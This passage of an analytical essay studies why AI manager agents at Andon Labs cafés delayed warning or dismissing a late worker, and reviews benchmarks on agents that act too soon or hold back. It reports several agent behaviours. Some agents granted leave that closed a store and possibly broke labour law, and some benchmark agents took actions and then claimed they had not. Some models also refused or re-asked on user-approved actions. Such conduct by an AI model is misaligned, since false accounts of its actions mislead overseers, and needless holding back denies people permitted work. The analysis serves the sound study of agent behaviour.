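Such training might make an agent try to please whoever is writing to it, or avoid harming anyone its decisions affect. Either tendency would make Luna lenient towards a worker who writes to apologise. But if Andon Labs writes to Luna about the worker, pleasing the company may mean being stricter, so only the tendency to avoid harm should keep Luna lenient.

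### What the two agents granted

Andon Labs reviewed about four months of staff management by two AI agents, Luna in San Francisco and Mona, which runs its Stockholm café. The agents approved all 26 requests for leave and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals, according to TechFeed. LobsterBlog reports that seven of the leave requests came with less than 48 hours' notice, and granting them left the store closed. The agents also paid above the market rate and offered more when workers asked. One offered to send an employee money through the payment app Venmo, although it had no account.

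It is hard to say how unusual 26 approvals are without knowing what the workers asked for. A manager who refused one request in ten would still approve 26 in a row about 6% of the time. The seven short-notice requests are better evidence of leniency because closing the shop is obviously bad for the business. It is unclear whether the 27 late arrivals include the 17 by the worker Luna later recommended dismissing. If they do, one person accounts for nearly two-thirds of them.

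Luna may have harmed one employee by approving their request to work every day in May to save for a car. LobsterBlog says that this broke California labour law, while TechFeed says only that it may have, since the state can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day. Luna later wrote, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one," but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of the cause. Still, the episode fits a tendency to please whoever is writing to the agent better than it fits a tendency to avoid harm, because limits on consecutive working days exist to protect workers.

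The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that employees and Andon Labs describe the AI bosses as "kind, but sometimes dumb". In many cases, either trait alone could explain what an agent does. An agent might approve leave on a day when nobody else can work because it favours the employee, or because it never checked the rota. To tell which, we would need a log in which the agent noted that the shop would have to close and approved the leave anyway.

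The financial cost of the leniency is also uncertain. Профиль's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian news report, says Andon Labs attributes the fall in the shop's bank balance partly to lenient management. The balance fell by $38,814 in five months, and rent for the same period would have come to $37,500. If Luna paid the rent from that account, the fall is weak evidence of what generous pay and leave cost the shop.

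Andon Labs' vending-machine agents gave customers unprofitable deals, which is also consistent with an eagerness to please. Reluctance to do serious harm can't explain those deals, because no customer stood to lose a job.

### Quick to hire

After the dismissal, Luna looked for a replacement, and Andon Labs replayed part of that search on other models. The application used in the replays had several warning signs, but according to TechFeed the models recommended hiring the applicant all 21 times. They treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience.

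Andon Labs then reminded the models of the dismissed worker's conduct. In 18 of the 21 replays, they now advised checking references before hiring. In the shop, Luna could not reach any of the referees the applicant had listed. It gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring them, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant missed out on the job only because Andon Labs eventually required at least one confirmed reference.

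These replays suggest that leniency is common across models, not just in Luna. They also make forgetting a less likely explanation for the final recommendation, since the models had just been reminded of what had gone wrong before and most had asked for references. But the task was to fill a vacancy, and that alone might lead a model to recommend the only applicant it can see. Luna had earlier turned down applicants who lacked retail experience, so it could disappoint people when it had a simple reason to.

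### Omission bias

The reluctance may also come from omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by not acting. Dismissing a worker causes harm by acting. Keeping an unreliable worker can also harm colleagues and customers, but that harm comes from doing nothing.

The first study in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, PNAS, 2025) gave the same 22 dilemmas to several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than the people did.

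The researchers found the same bias in a second study with 474 participants and in a third with 491, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. In the second study, they also found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could flip their advice. A model with this tendency might answer "no" to both "Should the café dismiss her?" and "Should the café keep her?"

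In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases. This directly supports the second view's claim about where reluctance comes from, although the models were older than those that ran the shop.

In the dilemmas where the models favoured inaction, acting for the best outcome meant breaking a moral rule, whereas in Luna's case the shop had a written rule that allowed dismissal after a warning. The models in the study also had a question to answer every time, so the study cannot show whether omission bias would stop an agent from raising a problem unprompted.

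Omission bias also fits the agents' wider record poorly, since they readily took actions such as hiring people and raising their pay. A tendency to answer "no" would have led them to refuse some of the 26 leave requests. It might even have favoured the dismissal, because in Профиль's version of the decisive message, Andon Labs asked Luna to consider whether the shop was really a suitable place for the worker, and answering "no" pointed to dismissal.

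### What Luna said and what it did

Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna published a post answering sceptical comments on Hacker News, a technology forum. Asked whether it could fire employees, Luna wrote, "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly". It said it would first work with an employee who was performing badly, and that it took threats to anybody's livelihood seriously.

The post is evidence only of how the model describes itself. An AI manager trying to reassure a sceptical public would be unlikely to write that it dismissed people casually. The post was also a poor guide to Luna's later behaviour. A manager who works with struggling employees before dismissing them would have discussed punctuality after the first few late arrivals, but Luna told the worker not to rush.

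The verbal warning that Luna proposed after finding the handbook is better evidence of reluctance, because Luna then had the policy in its context window. But an agent that followed the handbook strictly would also have stopped at a warning, so reluctance is needed only to explain why the warning was verbal rather than written. Luna also offered to go further, which we would not expect from an agent strongly inclined to protect the worker.

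Luna's stern message to the worker who left the shop unattended may not show how strict it would have been earlier. Mint quotes Luna's report to the Board as saying that the incident "reinforces the separation", which suggests that ending the worker's employment was already under discussion. The message was also less harsh than its opening implies, since Luna offered to deal remotely with whatever the worker needed and added "I've got you".

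Luna's failure to take the milder steps is harder to explain on this view. An agent that avoided harm in proportion to its severity would record late arrivals promptly, issue warnings a little less readily and hesitate longest over dismissal. Luna issued no warnings and didn't record most of the late arrivals. A log entry does the worker almost no immediate harm, and the worker need not see it. Eagerness to please could explain the missing warnings, but it explains the missing entries less well. Forgetting explains both, because an agent without the policy in its context window had no particular reason to keep count.

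### The dismissal case on seven models

Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal case on seven models, three times each. According to TechFeed, four models recommended dismissal in all three runs, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never recommended it, and Andon Labs did not explain why. The account doesn't give separate results for the other two models, but if each recommended dismissal once or twice, the total would be 14 to 16 of the 21 runs.

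When Andon Labs announced the dismissal on X, it claimed that "most models would have done the same", according to NDTV. Four out of seven is a majority, so the replays support that claim for these models. But three runs per model are too few to measure precisely how often each one recommends dismissal. A model that recommends it 80% of the time would have only about a 50% chance of doing so in all three runs.

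An X user predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would not dismiss the worker, so Andon Labs tested it too. It recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. TechFeed doesn't give the number of runs, but that percentage requires at least five. GPT-4o had been criticized for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, so its low rate fits the idea that agreeable models avoid severe decisions, though TechFeed notes that the test can't establish this. The test also doesn't show that GPT-4o and Terra differ, because a model that recommends dismissal 20% of the time would have about an even chance of never doing so in three runs.

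The replays would be much more informative if we knew exactly what the models read, but TechFeed says only that Andon Labs used the same scenario. If the models read only as far as the handbook, four of them were consistently stricter than Luna, which at that point proposed only a verbal warning. This would be strong evidence against a general reluctance. If they also read the talks and the leading question, those four only did what Luna did after its operators pressed it.

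The meaning of GPT-4o's result also depends on whether the leading question was included. If it was, a model that simply pleased the person asking should have recommended dismissal most of the time. GPT-4o mostly didn't, which would suggest that it was favouring the worker or following the handbook's order of penalties. If the question was left out, the result is little evidence of how GPT-4o responds to pressure.

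TechFeed also doesn't say whether the models had to choose from a set list of options or could answer freely. If they could answer freely, a run without a dismissal could have ended in a final warning, a request for more facts or a decision to leave the matter to Andon Labs. Terra's three runs could therefore show reluctance, a strict reading of the handbook or justified caution.

Regardless of how the replays worked, they presented the worker's case for the model to consider. Luna delayed on mornings when nobody had raised the case. A model may readily recommend dismissal when an operator brings it the whole record, yet still send a friendly reply to each late arrival. Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 in July, and its response to the 91-minute late opening that month suggests that a newer model doesn't remove this gap.

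Luna may also have been lenient on more models than the announcement suggests. The Next Web says Luna is built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs says it was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. Both could be true if Andon Labs changed the model after the shop opened. In that case, Luna may have been lenient on three Claude models, though all three come from Anthropic and may share much of their training.

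### Siding with employees or with the business

Andon Labs also tested models on scenarios in which the interests of employees and the business conflict. According to LobsterBlog, GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, sided with employees 63% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. If every answer counted for one side or the other, GPT-5.6 Sol sided with employees 26% of the time, 37 percentage points less than GLM 5.2.

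Such a large gap would be hard to explain if all models were equally lenient towards workers. It fits better with the idea that training shapes how lenient they are, since developers train their models differently. But LobsterBlog doesn't give the number of scenarios, their wording, or whether the models had to pick a side. If a model could propose a compromise, the result also depends on how Andon Labs classified compromises.

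A model that sides with an employee can still be doing the manager's job. An employer that withholds earned wages is in the wrong, and a good manager would side with the worker. The same model might still dismiss a worker who was repeatedly late after a fair warning. GPT-5.6 Terra's results are another reason to treat favouring employees and being reluctant to dismiss them as separate questions. It never recommended dismissal in the replays, even though GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same series, usually favoured the business in the other test.

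Petersson expects models to become less lenient. He told Time that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and to follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The more capable models were more consistent in the dismissal replays, which fits that forecast, but they may just be better at combining a long record with a written policy. According to News Anyway, however, Petersson said that the shop experiment had not shown an AI manager to be more ruthless or worse for the employee.

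### How to test for reluctance

If reluctance causes the delay, the delay should grow with the harm a decision would do to a person the agent knows, and it should persist even when the agent can see the rule. An experiment could use the test for forgetting, which includes the policy and a current count in every message, and vary the required step. Once the count reached three, some agents would have to make a note in the worker's file, others to issue a written warning, and others to dismiss the worker under a policy that allowed it at that point.

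Researchers would then count the runs between when each step was due and when the agent took it. The forgetting explanation predicts little delay for any step, while the reluctance explanation predicts that dismissal would take longest. Researchers would not ask the agent for a decision during these runs, because the aim is to see whether it acts unprompted.

The same design could test whether the agent delays to please the worker or to avoid harming them. In one version, the late worker would send the agent friendly messages every day. In another, the agent would get the same arrival times from a clock-in system and never hear from the worker. If the agent delayed only when it received messages, it would be responding to the person writing them. If it delayed just as long without them, avoiding harm would be the better explanation.

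Testing for omission bias requires a separate case in which the worker also loses the job if the agent does nothing. Suppose a café worker has a trial contract that ends on Friday unless the manager renews it. An agent with a strong omission bias would tend to let the contract lapse, while an agent reluctant to harm the worker would tend to renew it. Comparing the agent's decision here with its decision in an ordinary dismissal, keeping the worker and the record of lateness the same, would show which tendency was stronger.

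Even if agents did take longer over dismissals, the extra time might be justified. A wrongful dismissal does far more harm than an unnecessary note in a file, so a careful manager would also want more evidence before dismissing someone.

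## Third view: holding back is often right

An agent may be right to put off a severe decision even when it has its rule in front of it and isn't particularly lenient towards the worker. It can't easily reverse the decision, and it may soon know more. People who defend this view mostly worry about agents that act too readily.

### The case against agents that always proceed

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that developers should build agents to stop when they lack the information or authority to act safely. A user can notice and ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent with tools changes things outside the conversation, for instance by deleting a record or making a payment.

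Many such actions are irreversible, and taking one early limits what can be corrected later. Uncertainty also builds up, because an agent that guesses at one step bases the next steps on the guess. And agents usually go ahead silently, without recording what they didn't know, so nobody has a chance to object.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian take one example from the Microsoft AI Red Team's list of 26 ways agents fail. Someone asks a human-resources agent only for advice on managing an employee's poor performance, and the agent dismisses the employee. Luna made the opposite mistake and held back too much.

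The paper uses "compliance bias" to mean the incentive to proceed without justification. It traces this bias partly to training, in which human raters prefer confident replies that complete the task. Tests of agents also reward this behaviour. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. Some graders give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card. Companies also track completion rates, which fall when an agent stops to ask questions.

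According to the second view, similar training makes models too lenient. The two claims are compatible if training mainly teaches models to go along with whoever is writing. Such a model would make a payment when a user asks for one and reply kindly when a worker apologises for being late.

### What a justified pause contains

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call a justified pause "informed abstention". The agent names the unmet condition, holds back only the action that depends on it, and takes a step towards resolving the problem. It also leaves a record so that observers can tell the pause from a crash.

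The missing condition may be information. If a manager writes "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" and the company employs two Sarahs, the agent should ask which one. If the agent can't confirm a fact, such as whether a server has restarted, it should make one limited check and hand the problem to a person if the check fails. If it lacks authority, it should describe exactly what it plans to do and ask for approval.

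An agent considering a dismissal could face all of these gaps. To close them, it could ask the worker why they were late, compare the clock-in times with the door camera, and ask the employer to approve the decision. Andon Labs had good reason to keep final approval for itself because, as The Star quotes it admitting, "we weren't sure that current AI models would make this decision". But none of these gaps stopped Luna from recording a late arrival or telling the worker that lateness was a problem.

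To test the idea, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote software that intercepts a model's tool requests and checks them for missing information, unconfirmed facts and missing approval. They ran seven models through 144 simulated scenarios involving staff records, bonuses and servers. The agent should have stopped in 120 of them, and in the other 24 the user had explicitly approved the action.

Each model ran under three conditions. The baseline prompt told it to work efficiently and "not delay". A more cautious prompt told it to avoid guessing and to confirm that the user wanted to proceed with sensitive operations. The last condition added the software checks and an instruction not to ask again once the user had confirmed. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of scenarios in which the agent rightly stopped, and the second is the share of approved actions it carried out.

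| Model | Baseline prompt | Cautious prompt | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% / 25.0% | 75.8% / 4.2% | 90.8% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
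| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% / 54.2% | 77.5% / 66.7% | 88.3% / 83.3% |

With the baseline prompt, every model failed to stop in at least a fifth of the scenarios where it should have, which supports the paper's main complaint. But the models also held back without good reason. In one scenario, the assistant offers to pay Sarah Smith a $1,000 bonus and the user confirms, so asking again counts as a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out only 29.2% of the approved actions, despite the instruction not to delay.

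Claude Opus 4.6 therefore held back in about 71% of the approved scenarios and about 62% of the hazardous ones, so its pauses did not reliably indicate whether a pause was needed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this a second form of compliance bias, but that stretches the term, which they define as an incentive to proceed. It is simpler to say that the model was too hasty in some cases and too cautious in others.

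The figures for approved actions are rough. The researchers paraphrased 24 original scenarios to make 144, so the 24 approved scenarios probably come from only four originals. Misreading one original could therefore lower a model's score by 25 percentage points. The scenarios also did not involve dismissals, and Luna was running on a later Claude model.

The software checks would have done little about Luna's delay, because they start only when a model requests a tool, and Luna didn't try to issue a warning. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge a similar gap in their results. Models that declined to act before requesting a tool bypassed the checks and left no structured record of the reason.

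### The value of waiting

Economists have long studied when it is better to postpone an irreversible choice. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. A society can preserve the land now and build on it later, but it can't restore the wilderness after building. If better information is on the way, preserving the land lets the society use that information when it decides. Arrow and Fisher showed that being able to do so has value even to someone indifferent to risk.

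Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, a right to buy that its owner need not use. Building the factory uses up the option, so the factory has to earn enough to cover both its construction and the value of being able to wait. It can therefore make sense to postpone a project that already looks profitable.

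In both cases, waiting is valuable only because the decision maker expects to learn something that could change the choice.

### A worked example

Suppose a café worker is often late, and the manager agent is deciding whether to dismiss them. Dismissal would be a mistake if the worker would become reliable given a warning and some time. A mistaken dismissal costs $6,000, and each further month of lateness costs $400. All the figures are invented.

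Let *p* be the probability that dismissal is a mistake. Dismissing the worker today then has an expected loss of 6,000 × *p*. The agent could instead issue a formal warning and wait a month. If the month would show for certain whether dismissal is a mistake, the agent would pay $400 to avoid that loss. It should wait if

6,000 × *p* > 400, or *p* > 0.067.

At *p* = 0.2, the expected loss from dismissing today is $1,200, three times the cost of waiting, so the agent should issue the warning and wait.

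If the worker ignores the warning and *p* falls to 0.05, the expected loss from dismissal is $300. Another month would cost $400 and could save at most $300, however much the agent learned, so the agent should act. Waiting was prudent the first time but would now be procrastination, even if the agent writes "wait another month" in its notes both times.

Because *p* falls to 0.05 rather than zero, the warning in this example is an imperfect test. The agent should still have started with it. Suppose that 20% of the workers who would eventually become reliable are still late in the month after a warning, compared with 95% of the others. At a starting probability of 0.2, the chance that a worker ignores the warning is

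0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.80,

and the chance that dismissing such a worker is a mistake is 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05. Warning first costs $400 for the month plus an 80% chance of a dismissal with an expected loss of $300, or $640 in total. That is still much less than $1,200, although it leaves out the small chance that a worker improves for a month and then relapses. The imperfect test does raise the threshold for waiting, from 0.067 to about 0.083.

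The answer also depends on whose losses the agent counts. If the $6,000 covers only the café's costs, and the worker's lost income brings the total to $20,000, the threshold under a perfect test falls to 0.02. Even after the ignored warning, the expected loss from dismissal would be $1,000, and waiting another month could be worthwhile if there were still something to learn. An agent told only to make a profit might leave out the worker's losses and dismiss people sooner.

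### Waiting for someone else to do the work

An agent can also gain from delay even if it learns nothing about whether a decision is right. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025) study this in what they call a labour game. Several agents share a chore that takes a fixed number of units of work and has a deadline. At each step, an agent either does one unit and takes a small penalty, or does nothing and takes none. If the chore is unfinished at the deadline, every agent takes a larger penalty. The agents can communicate only through the work itself.

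An agent's labour capacity is the amount of work at which it would lose as much by working as by failing. If it loses 10 by failing and 2 for each unit of work, its capacity is 10 divided by 2, or five units. An agent on its own will finish any chore within its capacity, and the timing of the work makes no difference to it.

That changes when other agents might help, because each step the agent waits gives another agent a chance to do some of the work. Suppose the chore takes four units of work and the deadline is ten steps away. A capable agent waits for six steps and then, if nobody has helped, works through the last four. If two capable agents share the chore, both start when four steps are left and do one unit each. Each now sees that the other is willing to work, so both stop until the last step and then do the remaining two units together.

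Schiavone and colleagues prove that an agent never starts a chore it could not finish alone, even when its help would be useful. They also conclude that without a hard deadline, the agents put the chore off forever.

In the experiments that Schiavone and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, four agents, none of them language models, learned to play the game by trial and error. The two agents that could do the whole chore each did about half of it, and the group soon learned to finish at the last possible step. When the researchers cut the penalty for each agent's first unit of work by 90%, the two weaker agents contributed more.

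Despite the paper's title, this behaviour doesn't meet Steel's definition of procrastination. In the labour game, waiting has no penalty before the deadline and may save the agent some work, so the agent has no reason to expect to be worse off for it. By contrast, an agent that fails to apply its own attendance rule is delaying action that the rule requires now, and each further late morning harms the employer.

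The game resembles the San Francisco case in some ways. The handbook, as the press describes it, set no deadline for issuing a warning, and people at Andon Labs apparently spoke to the worker while Luna did nothing. But the theory applies only to an agent that is reluctant to give warnings and expects someone else might give them. Luna's replies to the late worker don't suggest it was leaving the matter to Andon Labs. Still, an operator could guard against this kind of delay by making one agent responsible for the warning and setting a date for it.

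### When prudent delay becomes procrastination

Waiting is prudent when a missing fact could change the decision, the agent is taking steps to learn it, and the expected benefit of learning it is greater than the harm from the delay. Setting a review date helps because it makes the agent compare the benefit and the harm again. The delay is procrastination if the agent's own rule calls for action and either no such fact is missing or the agent isn't trying to learn it.

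In the worked example, a month of waiting without a warning costs $400 and leaves *p* at about 0.2. If the agent then dismisses the worker, its total expected loss is $1,600, compared with $1,200 for dismissing them immediately and $640 for warning them first.

Luna's delay looks much like that wasted month. According to the more credible accounts, Luna gave no warnings, and no review date appears in any of the reports. Luna also didn't record most of the late arrivals, so it lost even the evidence that came in without any effort.

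Luna had told the worker not to rush, so the later late arrivals reveal little about how the worker would have responded to a warning. Luna was arguably still learning from them, since each one made it less likely that the worker would improve unprompted. But based only on what Luna knew, dismissal was still quite likely to be a mistake after the 17th late arrival.

A better defence of Luna is that the lateness cost the shop very little. Luna told the worker that the shop was always quiet between 10 and 11. If a month of lateness costs $50 rather than $400, the threshold in the example falls to about 0.008, and dismissal would be premature even after an ignored warning. But this is a reason to decide to keep the worker or relax the rule, and the reports don't describe Luna making either decision. The defence also doesn't apply to the Sunday when the shop opened more than an hour late.

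If Luna did warn the worker repeatedly, as Pandey reports, it used the early part of the delay well and procrastinated only later, when it kept waiting after the worker had ignored the warnings.

Luna was more careful once it had reread the handbook. The verbal warning it proposed would have supplied the missing formal step, and its later alternative to dismissal had an end date. Justified caution can explain these proposals, but not the weeks of friendly replies before them. An agent worried about dismissing someone by mistake should warn them early, because a warning does little harm and shows whether the worker can improve.

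## Whether agents delay in general: tests with bets, purchases and tool calls

Most experiments on when AI agents act have found that they act too soon rather than too late. Given a task, an agent usually goes ahead, even in many cases where it should stop. But nearly all of these experiments start with a request to the agent, and nobody asked Luna to give the late worker a warning.

### Agents that act too soon

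In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents give up a risky task when a prompt lets them. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 scenarios in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The user's request is harmless but leaves out important information. For example, a user might ask the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access without saying enough to identify her.

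Twelve models attempted the scenarios under three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting. The second told the agent it could quit at any time, and the third told it that it must quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information. Qwen3-32B, one of the twelve, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, and the strict instruction raised it by 0.39. The strict instruction lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03, which suggests that agents mostly gave up tasks they would have done badly anyway. The table gives results for five of the models.

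| Model | Quit when permitted | Quit under strict instruction | Safety, baseline | Safety, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.5% | 72.4% | 1.02 | 2.23 |
| GPT-4o | 30.3% | 57.9% | 0.91 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.2% | 19.3% | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% | 12.4% | 1.80 | 2.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that permission alone does not overcome. But acting was risky in every scenario, and without matching safe tasks, the study couldn't show how often the strict instruction made agents quit needlessly. GPT-5 almost never quit when permitted, yet it had the highest baseline safety score, so its low quit rate may reflect safer ways of doing the tasks rather than haste.

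*AgentAbstain* deals with the first problem by testing tasks in pairs. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the agent should carry out and a near copy in which one change, such as a broken tool or conflicting evidence, makes it wrong to go ahead. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the first task and explicitly declines or asks a question on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

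The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Gemini 3 Flash leaned furthest towards acting, passing 91.7% of the tasks it should have carried out and 43.6% of those it should have declined. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at declining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

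Some agents acted first and declined afterwards. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it took the action and then claimed it had not. Forgetting explains few of these errors. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after it had appeared in a tool result.

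In another 17.8% of those runs, the agent took no critical action but didn't say that it was declining. This looks more like Luna's silence, though here doing nothing was correct and the agent's mistake was not telling anyone.

The models declined tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, about as often as tasks that only required a report (63.0% and 62.0%). Krijnen and colleagues found that people defer more when a decision matters more, but this comparison shows no sign that models do the same. It is only a rough test, because sending an email or deleting a file usually does little harm.

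### Acts that nobody requested

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model must act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 pairs designed to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or who will see the result.

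In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 pm. The user either asks for that or asks the agent to review the calendar for conflicts and report what it finds. Across 12 such pairs and ten models, the share of trials in which a model chose to act was 78 to 100 percentage points lower when the user had not requested the action.

Three computer-science students judged the same scenarios and were much more willing than the models to approve unrequested acts. Their votes for acting fell from 80.6% when the act was requested to 52.8% when it wasn't, and a majority still thought the agent should go ahead in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that models hold back from unrequested acts in cases where people would want them to act.

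Claude Opus 4.8, which Luna was running on when it recommended the dismissal, was one of the ten models. It acted 78.3 percentage points less often when nobody had requested the action, 65.0 points less often when the stakes were higher, and 63.3 points less often when nobody could undo it. These results would lead us to expect delay from Luna, because a warning to a late worker is unrequested, and a dismissal has high stakes and is hard to undo.

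The comparison is imperfect because a user who asks only for a report has limited what the agent should do, whereas Luna's job included managing staff, so a warning was arguably within its instructions. The effects of stakes and reversibility are also uncertain, because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else. When Pochampally removed the flawed pairs, the effect of stakes rose to 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but fell from 41.7 to 12.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

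A model might also hold back because an action sounds dangerous. To check this, Pochampally wrote six groups of four scenarios that combined risky or mild wording with serious or trivial consequences. In one group, the action was to "permanently delete" or "remove" either a disposable cache file or a student's thesis. The table shows how far each factor shifted the average rate of acting, whether up or down, in percentage points.

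| Type of action | Shift from risky wording | Shift from real consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Changing code | 6 | 94 |
| Changing a calendar | 5 | 33 |
| Cleaning up files | 2 | 28 |
| Posting on social media | 7 | 11 |
| Committing to a purchase | 10 | 10 |
| Sending an email | 1 | 1 |

Consequences mattered at least as much as wording in every group, which is evidence against the idea that alarming words alone make models hesitate. That evidence is weaker for purchases, where wording had as large an effect as consequences. The models also differed most on purchases. Across the 27 purchasing scenarios, the share of trials in which a model acted ranged from 12.6% to 77.0%, depending on the model.

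When Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools, every model stopped to ask the user less often than when it had judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 4.2% of trials, down from 47.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.3%, down from 23.3%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. The gap is still another reason not to treat Andon Labs' replays of the dismissal as a guide to how models behave on the job.

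Three of the models also took a test in which a written policy settled whether to act or ask. Each averaged at least 97.3% accuracy across the two kinds of case, and all six errors were asking when the policy allowed the model to act. This fits the view that Luna would have applied its handbook if the policy and the facts had been in its context window. But the test policies covered permission for routine operations, and following them doesn't involve penalising a person.

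Nine of the ten models acted too readily more often than they held back needlessly, measured against the students' majority labels. Other benchmarks show the opposite. In SteerBench-Work, which Pochampally cites, models judged proposed actions and wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

### How sure a model must be before it acts

An agent that isn't sure what to do can hand the decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, calculate when it should. Suppose a wrong action costs *W*, escalating costs *L*, and the agent has a probability *p* of being right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, so the agent should escalate if

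(1 − *p*) × *W* > *L*, or *p* < 1 − *L*/*W*.

If a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, an agent should decide for itself only when it is at least 75% sure it is right (1 − 1/4). With a higher threshold it escalates too many decisions, and with a lower one it makes too many mistakes.

The researchers measured the thresholds of eight models using records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction, then chose to act on it or escalate. It also received a hint about the prediction's reliability, for instance that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. A model's implicit threshold is the reliability at which it escalates half the time.

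These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. If a model's threshold is above 100%, the straight line fitted to its answers implies that it would escalate most decisions even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

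The models had not been told how bad a mistake was compared with an escalation, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation, and counted how often each made the better choice by that measure. With this information, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose only from 62.0% to 63.9% with the information alone, but reached 78.8% when it also reasoned for longer.

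Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to read the reliability from the hint and calculate the expected cost. The model then chose correctly in all but one borderline case, even on a film dataset it had not seen in training. Without the hint, its accuracy dropped to about 84%. A manager agent rarely gets such a hint; nobody could have told Luna, for example, that dismissing this worker had an 80% chance of being right.

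*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* varies the rewards directly. Three older models were given graduate-level science questions with four options, and the prompt stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. A refusal always scored 0. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the expected score for answering is *p* − 8 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right. This is above 0 only when *p* is above about 89%, so a model that is less sure than that should refuse.

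Under those rewards, the models refused only 5% to 22% of the questions. In the most extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models had no reason to answer, yet they refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, even a random guess was worth 1.25 points on average, but the models still refused 3% to 6% of the questions. Refusing slightly too often in this setting was a smaller error than answering too often when they had nothing to gain.

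The models could do the arithmetic when the test was a gamble with no science in it. In that version, they chose whether to open one of four boxes, only one of which held a prize, and they refused 93% to 100% of the time when the odds were against them. The researchers read 100 responses from each version and found that the models had calculated expected values in 95 of the gambling responses but only 4 of the science ones. In one response without such a calculation, a model that was 95% confident decided that the possible loss of 8 points outweighed the gain of 1, although answering was worth 0.55 points on average.

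Luna's situation on those mornings was more like the science questions, because it was replying to a worker and the message didn't present a choice between warning them and letting the lateness pass.

### Bets declined and small stakes

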